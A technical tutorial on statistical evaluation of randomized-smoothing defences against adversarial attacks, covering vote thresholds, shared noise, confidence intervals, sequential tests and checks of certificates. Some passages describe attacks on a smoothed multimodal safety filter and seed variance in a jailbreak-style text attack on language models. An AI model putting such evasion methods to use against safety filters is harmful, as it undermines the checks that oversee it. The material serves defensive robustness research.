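Pairing doesn't separate the effects of two settings that change together. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* tests a classifier that adds noise to a network's internal features instead of to the pixels. It reports that when the noise was doubled at test time, accuracy under attack rose from 54.06% to 56.16% among the inputs the classifier answered. But the rule for rejecting inputs also changed, from the network's confidence to a vote count, so the gain could come from either change.

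### Threshold curves and false reversals

A threshold curve plots accuracy against the number of votes a class needs. With stored votes, each image's count is fixed, so a higher threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. The shares of correct and wrong answers therefore can't rise, and the share of abstentions can't fall.

With fresh noise at each threshold, the image with p = 0.65 fails a threshold of 60 votes but passes one of 62 in 0.125 × 0.770 ≈ 9.6% of comparisons. Such reversals can also occur in accuracy averaged over a test set. If 50 of 500 images have p = 0.65 and the classifier always accepts the other 450, raising the threshold from 60 to 61 lowers the expected number of correct answers by about 2.4. With fresh noise, measured accuracy still has about a one in five chance of going up.

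As the threshold rises, accuracy among the answers given can rise or fall, even when the same stored votes are used for every threshold. Suppose a classifier gives correct answers on two images, with 61 and 90 votes, and a wrong answer on a third, with 80. Its accuracy among the answers given is 67% at a threshold of 60, 50% at 62 and 100% at 85. Reversals in a plot of this accuracy against the threshold may therefore be real.

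A smooth curve can still be imprecise, because all its points share the same noise and images, so an unlucky sample can shift the whole curve. Testing many points together is also harder than testing two. *Control-variate models of common random numbers for multiple comparisons with the best* (1993) notes that exact simultaneous inference is typically impossible when common random numbers link more than two systems, and develops models under which it becomes possible. An evaluator who cares about one pair of thresholds should specify that pair before looking at the curve.

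### Perturbation sizes

An attacker allowed perturbations up to size 1.0 can also use any perturbation allowed at a limit of 0.5. An attack that works at 0.5 therefore also counts at every larger limit, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the limit increases. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument to show that certified accuracy can't rise as the attacker is allowed larger perturbations.

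Measured accuracy can still rise with the attack limit if the search does worse at the larger limit. This happened in the vehicle-path tests by Schumann and colleagues, where a smoothed model's error fell slightly when the limit rose. If the attacker had kept the perturbation from the smaller limit, the error would have stayed about the same.

To avoid this, the evaluator works from the smallest limit to the largest and adds the image chosen at each limit to the candidates for the next. The evaluator then uses the selection noise to decide whether a new candidate should replace that image. If none does, the same image is scored on the same noise and gets the same result. Once the selection votes show that an image is clearly misclassified, the evaluator can keep it for all larger limits and skip further searches.

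If the evaluator skips the selection votes and counts every success on the scoring noise as a success at all larger limits, the curve will never rise. But this also carries lucky results forward, just as counting any failure among several attacks does. Shared scoring noise reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator instead chooses on the selection noise, the curve may rise slightly in places, and more scoring votes will reduce these rises.

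### The attack has to change with the threshold

Re-reading stored votes shows how one finished attack performs at each threshold, but not how the classifier would perform against an attacker who knows the threshold and adapts to it.

Suppose a classifier takes 100 votes among three classes, and an attacker can choose between two perturbed images. On the first image, the correct class gets 10% of votes on average and each wrong class gets 45%. On the second, the correct class gets 35% and one wrong class gets 65%. If the class with the most votes wins, both images almost always produce a wrong answer, and an attacker who minimises the correct class's share chooses the first. If the classifier instead answers only when a class gets at least 60 votes, the first image produces a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of calls, because its wrong votes are split, but the second still produces a wrong answer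 in 87.5% of calls. An evaluator who only applied the threshold to the votes already recorded on the first image would wrongly conclude that it had removed nearly all wrong answers.

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* shows how large this effect can be. One of its baselines, AWP, is a deterministic network that is trained to resist attacks and rejects inputs when it has low confidence in its answer. Under a set of five common attacks, AWP answered correctly every time on 44.06% of images and gave an accepted wrong answer at least once on 25.45%. Under a second set of six attacks, including three that try to widen the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, the correct share was again 44.06%, but the wrong share rose to 39.05%. The paper suggests that these three attacks work better once rejection is applied because rejection depends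 on that gap.

Feature-level smoothing lost even more of its apparent advantage. Its accuracy among the paper's counted answers was 9.0 points above AWP's under the first set of attacks and 3.2 points above under the second. (The two experiments list slightly different clean accuracies for the smoothed model, so the comparison is cleaner for AWP.)

The evaluator should rerun the attack for each threshold and keep the scoring noise fixed. They can also add the candidates found for one threshold to those for the others, since an image that is weak against one threshold may be the strongest against another.

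Rerunning the attack adds randomness that shared scoring noise can't cancel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, ran versions of a text attack on the same 50 prompts with three random seeds. Their reference version succeeded on 90%, 88% and 86% of prompts, while a version that used gradients succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4%. If an attack's results vary as much as the second version's, a difference of a few percentage points between thresholds would mean little without many more runs. The amount of search should also be the same at every threshold. Chen and colleagues limited all the versions they compared to 100 steps and reported a stronger 500-step attack separately.

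### Separate noise for each image

Noise should be shared across settings but not across images, or one unlucky set can affect the whole test set, as with fixed-seed smoothing. For N images whose results each have variance v and a correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the average is

(v/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 500 images at p = 0.65 and a threshold of 60, v is 0.109. With independent noise, the standard error of the average is 1.5 percentage points. It rises to 3.6 points if the correlation ρ is 0.01, and to 10.5 points if ρ is 0.1. More images would hardly reduce these larger errors, because the part of the variance that comes from ρ doesn't shrink as N grows.

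For each image, the evaluator can seed the scoring generator with the run's seed and the image's number. Every setting is then scored on the same noise for a given image, and different images get different noise, without the evaluator having to store the samples. The attack needs its own generator, because if the two shared one, an extra restart at one threshold would shift all the later draws and break the pairing. Simulation researchers call this matching of draws synchronisation, and Glasserman and Yao prove that, when the two systems being compared are close enough, it beats any other assignment of draws that changes the result.

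### Choosing the threshold on other images

A threshold chosen because it did well on certain images and noise samples will usually do a little worse on new ones. As with attack candidates, the best of several noisy estimates is partly due to luck. A designer should therefore choose the threshold on one set of images and report results on another, with new noise.

The classifier in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* takes 100 votes on each input and rejects the input if the leading class has too few. Its threshold is the highest that rejects at most 10% of the clean test images it would have labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, this meant that a class needed 33 votes. The criterion comes from earlier work that introduced CCAT, a detector trained to have low confidence on attacked images. That detector's threshold could reject at most 1% of the clean images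 it classified correctly.

The limit counts only correct answers lost to rejection, so total rejections can exceed it. The classifier was right on 77.68% of clean images without rejection, and 89.63% of the answers it gave were right with rejection. If it used the full 10% allowance, it answered on only about 75% of clean images.

A minimum number of votes also doesn't check how far the top class is ahead of the runner-up, as the test in PREDICT does. With ten classes, a class can win with 33 votes against 32, which is almost no evidence about which class the ideal classifier would choose. At α = 0.001, PREDICT would accept a class with 33 votes only if the runner-up had at most 10. The paper applies a test of this kind to its test images and reports a 0.0045 probability of an incorrect prediction, but the 33-vote rule alone doesn't guarantee that figure, because it depends on how far apart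 the top two classes were on those images.

The paper chose the threshold on the test set to give every method exactly the same rejection allowance, and acknowledges that a separate validation set could be used in practice. Using the test set probably did little harm. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a 10% rejection rate has a standard error of only 0.3 points, and the paper set the threshold using clean images, not results under attack. With 500 images, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and a threshold that just met the limit on those images could easily exceed it on others.

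How the paper counts rejections matters more. Its main measure is the number of images that the classifier always accepts and gets right, divided by that number plus the number of images with at least one accepted wrong answer. The table shows CIFAR-10 results under the stronger set of attacks, with the same 10% limit for every method.

| Method | Always accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong at least once | The paper's accuracy measure |
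|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 44.06% | 39.05% | 53.01% |
| Feature-level smoothing | 43.16% | 33.69% | 56.16% |
| CCAT | 0.00% | 8.52% | 0.00% |

Feature-level smoothing beats AWP on the paper's measure because it gives fewer wrong answers. If abstentions count as failures, it does slightly worse than AWP because it gives slightly fewer correct answers. CCAT gives by far the fewest wrong answers, but only because attacks could make it reject every image.

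### A threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵

Delattre and colleagues smooth a safety filter that reads a picture and a text together. They add Gaussian noise to the picture, replace some of the text's tokens at random, and have LLaVA-Guard label each noisy pair as safe or unsafe. The smoothed filter flags the pair if the probability of an "unsafe" label exceeds a threshold τ. Majority voting corresponds to τ = 0.5, but they set τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one label in 21,700, a choice they attribute to Chen and colleagues.

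Such a low threshold makes the filter hard to evade. When only the picture changes, the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), the same formula as for the vote probability that PREDICT needs, except that p is now the probability of an "unsafe" label before the attack. Since Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.91, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to τ adds 3.91σ to every radius. To certify a radius of 2σ, the base filter has to label only 2.8% of the noisy pairs unsafe, compared with 97.7% under majority voting. The formula therefore implies that a low threshold reduces how confident the filter must be in its "unsafe" label, whereas Delattre and colleagues argue that it requires high confidence. The low threshold can also cause false alarms, because the filter must flag any harmless input that gets an "unsafe" label on more than one in 21,700 noisy copies. A threshold curve for such a filter should therefore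 show false alarms as well as missed attacks.

The threshold also determines how many samples an evaluator needs. With 10,000 samples, the number Delattre and colleagues use for certificates, four "unsafe" labels are enough to show at 99% confidence that an input's probability is above τ.

Showing that an attack has pushed the probability below τ is much harder. Even if no sample gets an "unsafe" label, the evaluator needs enough of them that this would be unlikely at a probability of τ. For 99% confidence, the condition is

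(1 − τ)ⁿ ≤ 0.01,

which requires about 100,000 samples. Delattre and colleagues report that 10,000 samples take about 156 seconds for image-only smoothing on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, one such check would take about 26 minutes per attacked input.

Taking too few votes also changes the effective threshold. With 1,000 votes, the smallest possible share above zero is 0.001, so at any threshold below that, a single "unsafe" label is enough to flag the input. An input with an "unsafe" probability of 0.0002, more than four times τ, should be flagged, but it would get no "unsafe" labels in 82% of calls. Pairing the noise can't help, because these thresholds all give the same result on the stored votes.

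The attack in Delattre and colleagues' paper used 1,000 samples to estimate its objective on 20 examples. They report a "safe" figure of 74% at the certified limits and 90% when the attacker could add four more tokens, and conclude that the attack didn't violate the certificate. They first describe this figure as the share of trials in which the smoothed "safe" probability passed the decision threshold, but then compare it with the 99.995% needed for a violation, as though it were the probability itself. Only the second reading fits their conclusion. Even then, an average over 20 examples doesn't show whether any single one crossed the threshold, and 1,000 samples without an "unsafe" label would only show that the "unsafe" probability is below 0.46%, which is 100 times τ.

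A comparison in the same paper suggests that it used more than one threshold. The other defence, MMCert, labels random subsets of the picture and text. With half of each kept, the paper reports that none of 100 examples exceeded τ and that their average "unsafe" probability was 0.12. Both can't be true at τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, since an average of 0.12 requires at least one example at 0.12 or higher, but both could be true at τ = 0.5. If the paper used that higher threshold for MMCert only, the zero is weak evidence about how the two defences compare. Stored votes from both would make it possible to redo the comparison at any threshold the number of samples can resolve.

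## Confidence intervals and significance tests

Uncertainty in measured robust accuracy comes partly from the votes on each attacked image and partly from the choice of test images. More votes make the prediction on each image more certain, but they hardly narrow the confidence interval for the whole test set.

### Deciding whether one image is misclassified

If the evaluator finalizes the attacked image before scoring it, the number k of correct votes out of n follows a binomial distribution with success probability p. The evaluator can use the same binomial test as PREDICT to check whether p differs from 1/2. In the linear example, the attack of size 0.9 leaves about 58 of 100 votes correct. The two-sided p-value is 0.13, so 100 votes are too few to show that p differs from 1/2. With 579 correct votes out of 1,000, almost the same share, the p-value is below one in a million.

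The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every value of p that such a test would not reject. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the p at which a count of k or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the p at which a count of k or fewer would have that probability. The interval runs from 0.48 to 0.68 for 58 votes out of 100, and from 0.55 to 0.61 for 579 out of 1,000. If the whole interval lies below 1/2, the attack has changed the ideal classifier's answer. If the whole interval lies above 1/2, the attack has failed. If the interval contains 1/2, the image is undecided. With more than two classes, the evaluator compares the correct class with its strongest rival, as PREDICT does.

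The number of votes needed grows quickly as p approaches 1/2. For a two-sided test at level α that should reach the right verdict with probability 1 − β, the normal approximation gives

n ≈ [(z_{α/2}/2 + z_β√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 1/2)]²,

where z_a is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a.

| Vote probability p | Votes for an 80% chance of a verdict at α = 0.05 | Votes for a 95% chance of a verdict at α = 0.001 |
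|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 190 | 600 |
| 0.55 | 780 | 2,400 |
| 0.52 | 4,900 | 15,200 |
| 0.51 | 19,600 | 60,900 |

In the linear example, p = 0.52 means the attack stopped only 0.025 short of the boundary. Attacks leave many images this close to the boundary, so evaluators may need more votes for attacked images than for clean ones.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that certifying with 10 to 100 times fewer votes commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. This figure describes images far from a tie. They approximate the lower bound on p, the true share of votes, by p̂ − z_α√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share and n is the number of votes. By this formula, an image with p = 0.52 gets, on average, only about a quarter of its true radius from 10,000 votes at α = 0.001, and usually none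 from 1,000.

The version of CERTIFY that Seferis and colleagues print uses the same sample to pick the leading class and count its votes. If two classes are evenly matched, either could lead by luck, so the failure rate can be as high as 2α. Computing the bound at α/2 corrects this. So does picking the class from a separate first sample, as Cohen and colleagues do.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, is conservative because a count of n votes can take only n + 1 values. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example with two votes and α = 0.05. The lower limit is 0, 0.025 or 0.224, depending on the count, so the interval always contains any p above 0.224. Voráček proposes a version that draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to interpolate between neighbouring limits. This version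 errs with probability exactly α, and he proves that no other valid interval is tighter.

The gain is largest when p is near 1. If all 100,000 votes agree and the random number is 0.5, the largest certifiable radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The evaluator must draw that number only once, because redrawing it until the radius looks good would be another form of selection. Near p = 1/2, the two intervals are almost the same, so the ordinary one is good enough for scoring attacks.

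### The interval for a test set

Suppose the classifier answers correctly on 250 of 500 attacked images. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval is 50% ± 4.4 points. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 45.5% to 54.5%, is nearly the same.

This interval already includes the randomness of the votes, provided that each image has one recorded answer and its own noise. If aᵢ is the probability of a correct answer on image i, and ā is the average over all images the classifier might be given, the variance of one recorded result is

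ā(1 − ā) = E[a(1 − a)] + Var(a).

E[a(1 − a)] is the variance from the votes, and Var(a) is the variance from differences between images. Suppose the classifier is always right on 200 of the 500 images, always wrong on another 200, and right half the time on the remaining 100. The votes then contribute 0.05 and the images 0.20, for a total of 0.25. With many more votes per answer, the classifier would become reliably right or reliably wrong on each of the 100 uncertain images. If those images split evenly between right and wrong, the votes would contribute nothing and the images 0.25, so the total and the confidence interval would stay the same.

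Averaging many separate answers on each image removes the within-image variance of 0.05 but leaves the variance between images. This narrows the interval only from ±4.4 points to ±3.9, and further answers can't narrow it more. Reducing it to ±1 point with one answer per image takes about 9,600 images, nearly the full CIFAR-10 test set.

If the claim is only about these 500 images, choosing them adds no uncertainty, and only the vote noise remains. Readers usually want to know how the classifier would do on other images, so a paper should say whether its interval applies to other images or only to those tested.

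### Combining the two with a bootstrap

The formula above works for a simple percentage. Accuracy among the answers given, or the difference between two thresholds, is easier to handle with a bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 images from the test set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the result from the stored answers for those images.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

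Each image keeps its stored answer, which already reflects the randomness of the votes, so this procedure also accounts for vote noise. For plain accuracy, it again gives ±4.4 points.

A two-level bootstrap also redraws the answers within each chosen image, which requires several stored answers per image. It counts the vote noise twice, because that noise is already in the stored answers. In the example above, this raises the standard error from 2.02 to 2.05 points with ten answers per image, which is harmless, and from 2.12 to 2.18 with only two. Redrawing only the answers, with the images fixed, is more useful because the spread of the results measures how much of the uncertainty more votes could remove.

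The bootstrap fails when an attack never succeeds. If the attack fails on all 500 images, every resample also has a success rate of zero, and the interval has no width. The binomial calculation still gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 0.6%, because an attack with that true success rate would fail on all 500 images about 5% of the time. Resampling images also doesn't account for variation due to the choice of seed in fixed-seed smoothing.

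### Two defences on the same images

Suppose an evaluator attacks two defences, A and B, on the same 500 images and gets these results:

| | B correct | B not correct |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 224 | 26 |
| A not correct | 14 | 236 |

A is correct on 250 images and B on 238, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. If the evaluator treated the results as two separate samples, the gap would have a standard error of 3.2 points and a p-value of about 0.45. This ignores the fact that A and B were both right or both wrong on 460 of the images.

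McNemar's test uses only the 40 images on which the two defences differed. If neither defence were better, each of these images would be equally likely to favour A or B, like 40 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would then have a probability of about 0.08. The approximate 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 4.9 points. The data therefore suggest that A is better but don't establish it, nor do they show that the two are equal. If the proportions stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 1,100 images for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

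More votes can help when comparing two classifiers, even though they don't narrow the interval for a single accuracy. In the earlier example with 100 uncertain images, two copies of one classifier with separate noise would disagree on about 50 of them. Each copy is equally likely to be the correct one, so these disagreements don't bias the test, but they give the accuracy gap a standard error of 1.4 points. With enough votes per answer, the copies would agree on almost every image. Pairing the noise also removes some of this variation.

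### Ten false certificates

With α = 0.001 and 10,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most ten, and the chance of at least one could exceed 99.99%. This is acceptable when reporting an average, as long as the average includes the correction that Cohen and colleagues derive in an appendix.

Only images that are not truly robust at the chosen radius can get a false certificate there. There are at most m of these in a test set of m images, and each gets one with probability at most α. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent variables exceeds its mean, then shows that with probability at least 1 − ρ the number of false certificates is at most

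αm + √(2mα(1 − α)log(1/ρ)) + log(1/ρ)/3.

With m = 10,000 and α = ρ = 0.001, this is 10 + 11.7 + 2.3 = 24. (An exact binomial calculation gives 21.) Cohen and colleagues subtract this from the number of certified images and adjust slightly for the truly robust ones, to get

certified accuracy ≥ [Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)log(1/ρ)/m) − log(1/ρ)/(3m)] / (1 − α),

where Y is the number of images that CERTIFY labels correctly and certifies at the radius. A raw figure of 49% on 10,000 images becomes 48.8%. On 500 ImageNet images, they found the corrected and raw curves almost indistinguishable. The correction covers only the vote noise, so the test-set interval of ±4.4 points still applies.

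The bound holds at each radius separately, but it can be extended to all radii at once. A certificate can be false only if the image's lower bound on p is too high, and each image has the same lower bound at every radius. With 99.9% confidence, at most 24 of the 10,000 images have a lower bound that is too high, so the evaluator can subtract 0.24 percentage points from the whole curve.

Some users need every certificate to be right. Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error probability equally among the certificates, so 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 requires α = 0.0000001 for each. This reduces the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 votes only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

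A failure rate can refer to images as well as votes. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote probability from the clean image, so a certificate needs no votes when the system is in use. It then subtracts a safety margin from the prediction. The margin is set by comparing the network's predictions with Clopper–Pearson bounds on a separate set of calibration images. The bounds fail with probability at most β and the margin with probability at most γ, so the certificate fails with probability at most β + γ. This failure rate is an average over new images from the same source as the calibration images, so it need not apply to an image that an attacker has already altered. CERTIFY's α, by contrast, applies to any image that doesn't depend on the votes.

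### Several radii or thresholds

An evaluator who compares two defences at five radii runs five tests, any of which could show a difference by chance. Bonferroni's correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/5 = 0.01 at each radius. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but rejects at least as many hypotheses. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large.

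| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | Both |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | Holm only |
| 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Neither |
| 0.030 | 0.01 | 0.0250 | Neither |
| 0.080 | 0.01 | 0.0500 | Neither |

Both methods remain valid when the tests use the same images and votes, as they do here. Bonferroni is simpler for intervals. For five accuracies near 50%, each measured on 500 images, it replaces the 95% intervals with 99% intervals, which widens the margin from ±4.4 to ±5.8 points.

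For a whole curve of certified accuracy, a better method is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an entire empirical distribution. It applies because the accuracy at radius r is the share of images with a certified radius above r. It gives a margin of √(log(40)/(2 × 500)) ≈ 6.1 points at every radius simultaneously, which is narrower than the Bonferroni margin for eight or more radii with accuracy near 50%.

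### The best of many models at each radius

Salman and colleagues plot what they call an upper envelope. For each radius, they take the highest certified accuracy that any of their models achieved. Their CIFAR-10 settings allow 640 combinations of noise level, attack type and other training choices, and their ImageNet settings allow 24. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues show how an envelope differs from the accuracy of one classifier:

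| | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| σ = 1.0 | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| Upper envelope | 61% | 43% | 22% | 14% |

No single classifier in the table has all the accuracies in the last row. A user must choose a model before knowing how large the perturbation will be, so the envelope describes what a training method can achieve rather than how a deployed system would perform.

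The envelope also overstates accuracy if the same images are used to choose the best model and to score it, because luck helps determine which model scores highest. Suppose 24 models have the same true accuracy of about 50%, and any two of them disagree on 8% of the images, like the two defences above. On 500 images, the highest-scoring model would appear about 1.7 points more accurate than it is. On 10,000 images, even the best of 640 such models would appear only about 0.6 points more accurate than it is.

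These biases are too small to explain the main results. On ImageNet at a radius of about 0.5, the new models beat the old ones by 7 points, even though the old figure was also the best over several noise levels. Salman and colleagues also plot one representative model for each noise level, and their models still do better. The selection would matter more for a claimed gain of one or two points on 500 images.

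They also use an envelope for accuracy under attack, taking the maximum over four noise levels. This is riskier than it is for certificates, because the model with the highest accuracy may be the one on which the attack worked worst, and a larger test set doesn't correct that. As with vote thresholds, it is safer to choose the model on separate validation images.

### Adding votes until the result is clear

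Taking another hundred votes and checking again whenever an interval includes 1/2 raises the chance of a false result. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of error when it is checked once. If p is exactly 1/2 and the evaluator checks after each of ten batches of 100 votes, the chance that at least one interval excludes 1/2 is about 19% in the normal approximation. With no limit on the number of batches, a false result is certain eventually. *Bayes, E-values and Testing (2026)* makes the general point that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the decision to stop depends on the data.

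A fixed number of votes avoids this but wastes computation on easy images. Voráček notes that when the true probability is 0.5 and the question is whether it exceeds 0.4, 1,000 votes reduce the chance of a wrong answer to about two in a billion, so the usual 100,000 are unnecessary. On a hard image, even 100,000 may be too few, and the evaluator can't test again with more votes without exceeding the permitted error probability.

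A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives an interval after every vote, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain p, so the evaluator can stop whenever they like. Voráček gives two ways to build one.

One way to keep the total error rate of repeated checks at or below α is to check only after 1, 2, 4, 8, … votes and give the kth check an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)). This works because the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … add up to one. The check at 1,024 votes is the eleventh and uses α/132. Doubling the number of votes between checks keeps the number of checks small and makes the interval's width optimal up to a constant factor.

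The other way is to bet against each possible value of p. For each value, the bettor starts with one unit of money. After H correct votes out of t, they bet a fraction q̂ = (H + 1/2)/(t + 1) of their money that the next vote will be correct and the rest that it will be wrong. A winning bet on "correct" pays 1/p times the stake, and one on "wrong" pays 1/(1 − p). If p is the true value, the bets are fair, and the bettor's money stays the same on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The evaluator therefore removes from the interval every value of p against which the bettor's money has reached 1/α.

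If 60% of the votes are correct, a bet against p = 1/2 reaches 1,000 units after about 510 votes, which rules out 1/2 at α = 0.001. A test with a fixed number of votes would need about 270. Being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of votes here, but the evaluator doesn't have to guess that number in advance.

Voráček compared these methods with an earlier one that checks the votes after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 have been collected, with an error rate of α/4 for each check. The earlier method is also valid, but its checks are far apart and it abstains on hard cases. The table shows the average number of votes needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was certifiable at a given radius.

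| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four planned looks | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
| Doubling checks | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

An attacked image may have a p so close to 1/2 that even a confidence sequence would run for a very long time. The evaluator should set a maximum number of votes and report how many images remained undecided at that limit.

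*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing (2025)* extends the method to base classifiers that return scores instead of labels, using betting-based sequences to estimate the margin between the leading class and its best rival. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment (2026)* extends it to votes among a language model's answers, where the possible answers aren't known beforehand. It opens a separate bet for each answer when that answer first appears, and requires larger winnings for answers allotted a smaller share of the permitted error. The same scheme could certify whichever class leads a smoothed classifier's vote, without a separate sample to guess that class.

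A designer can choose a vote threshold with the method in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection (2026)*, which runs a separate sequential test for each setting to check whether its error rate is above a limit. The method multiplies the evidence from successive rounds, so the designer can add images until some setting passes.

Betting can also test an attack while it is still running. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees (2026)* describes tests that stay valid when the auditor chooses each new case in light of earlier results. To test the claim that the ideal classifier is correct on every image the attack tries, the evaluator can score each new candidate with fresh noise and bet only on wrong votes, at the odds for p = 1/2. If the claim is true, these bets lose money or break even on average. Reaching 1,000 units is therefore strong evidence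 that at least one candidate fooled the ideal classifier, no matter how the attack chose its candidates or when it stopped. The test doesn't identify which one, so the evaluator still has to score the most likely candidate separately.

### Training runs and attack seeds

Everything so far treats the trained model as fixed. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to account for differences between models that the same method produces from different random starts. McNemar's test on one model from each method can't account for these differences, however many images it uses.

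Suppose five training runs give robust accuracies of 48.2%, 50.6%, 49.0%, 51.4% and 49.8% on the same 500 images. The mean is 49.8% and the standard deviation is 1.3 points. With only five runs, the t distribution gives a 95% confidence interval of ±1.6 points for the method's average accuracy. This interval applies only to these 500 images, and adding runs does little to reduce the uncertainty from the choice of images. To account for variation in both runs and images, the evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples both, although five runs are few for this.

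A comparison by Salman and colleagues shows why the number of models matters. They report a certified accuracy of 68.2% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel value, against 63.8 ± 0.5% for earlier work. Their figure comes from whichever of all their trained models did best at the corresponding Euclidean radius. The difference is probably too large to be due to luck in the test images, but the best of many models doesn't show what a typical training run would give.

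Repeating the complete attack with new seeds measures how reproducible its result is, so the evaluator should report the mean and range of accuracy across the repeats, not just the lowest value. If the lowest value reflects a stronger attack, the evaluator can pool the candidates from all the repeats, then select and score them again with new noise.

Running three attack seeds on each of three trained models gives nine results from only three training runs. The evaluator should first average over the attack seeds for each model, then compare the three averages.

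### The numbers to report

The table lists the minimum for one robustness claim, with invented values where an example helps.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | σ = 0.5, 1,000 votes, α = 0.001, fresh noise on every call |
| Attack | Euclidean size 1.0, SmoothAdv loss, 20 steps, 128 noise samples redrawn at each step, 10 restarts |
| Scoring | One answer per image on fresh noise, number of votes fixed in advance |
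| Images | 500, chosen at random before the attack |
| Outcome | 250 correct, 205 wrong, 45 abstentions |
| Interval for robust accuracy | 45.5% to 54.5%, covering votes and images |
| Images near a tie | 12 still undecided at the maximum number of votes |
| Certified accuracy at the same size | 37%, with α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes per image |
| Comparison with another defence | 26 images favour A and 14 favour B, p = 0.08 |
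| Number of things tried | 24 models compared on validation images, one radius, one threshold, three versions of the attack |
| Training runs | Five, from 48.2% to 51.4% |
| Attack seeds | Three complete repeats for each model, with mean and range |

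## Checking results against certificates and code

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so an evaluator who has both can check one against the other. For the ideal classifier, accuracy under attacks of size up to r should not fall below certified accuracy at r, apart from sampling error. If it does, the scoring, the certificate or the code may be faulty.

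### What has to match

The check works only if both figures describe the same classifier, the same images and the same kind of perturbation.

| What must match | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Base classifier and preprocessing | The two figures describe different smoothed classifiers |
| Noise level σ | The certificate doesn't apply to the attacked classifier |
| Images | Two samples of 500 can differ by several points by chance |
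| Norm | On CIFAR-10, a change of 2/255 in every pixel value has a Euclidean length of 0.435 |
| Units | The same number can stand for different distances |
| Denominator | Leaving out images that the classifier already got wrong raises the accuracy |
| Abstentions | One figure may count them as failures while the other leaves them out |

It is easy to overlook the units of σ and the certified radius, which depend on whether noise is added before or after the images are standardised. Cohen and colleagues add noise to the raw pixel values and then standardise them, which for CIFAR-10 includes dividing by about 0.2. Noise with σ = 0.5 added after standardising would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1 in pixel units, and a certified radius of 1.0 would be only about 0.2. In some comparisons with older methods, they preprocessed the images before adding noise, and they warn that the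 CIFAR-10 radii from those comparisons aren't comparable with the others in the paper.

Abstentions need care because PREDICT and CERTIFY abstain for different reasons. If three classes get 45%, 30% and 25% of the votes, PREDICT returns the leading class once it has enough votes. CERTIFY abstains no matter how many votes it samples, because the leading class has less than half. Certified accuracy can therefore be well below ordinary accuracy even without an attack. Salman and colleagues report that at radius 1.0, CERTIFY abstained on 29.5% of CIFAR-10 images for the best older model and 5.8% for their own best model.

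### Checking each image

Comparing overall certified accuracy with overall accuracy under attack can miss even a serious error. Suppose 185 of 500 images (37%) have a certificate at radius 1.0, and 250 (50%) are still classified correctly under an attack of that size. Certified accuracy is the lower of the two, as it should be. But all 250 could be among the 315 images without a certificate, in which case every certificate would be false.

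The evaluator should instead list the images that were classified correctly with a certified radius larger than the attack's perturbation, but were misclassified after the attack. Without voting errors, this list would be empty. The test-set margin of ±4.4 points doesn't apply because both results are for the same images. A few certificates may be false by chance, but with 500 images and α = 0.001, the probability of more than four false ones is below 0.1%.

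Counting abstentions as failures can also produce apparent violations. In the linear example, the attack of size 0.9 is within the certified radius and g still classifies the image correctly, but PREDICT with 100 votes usually abstains. On a test set of such images, certified accuracy at 0.9 would be about 100%, while measured accuracy under this scoring would be about 4%. With 10,000 votes, measured accuracy would rise to practically 100%.

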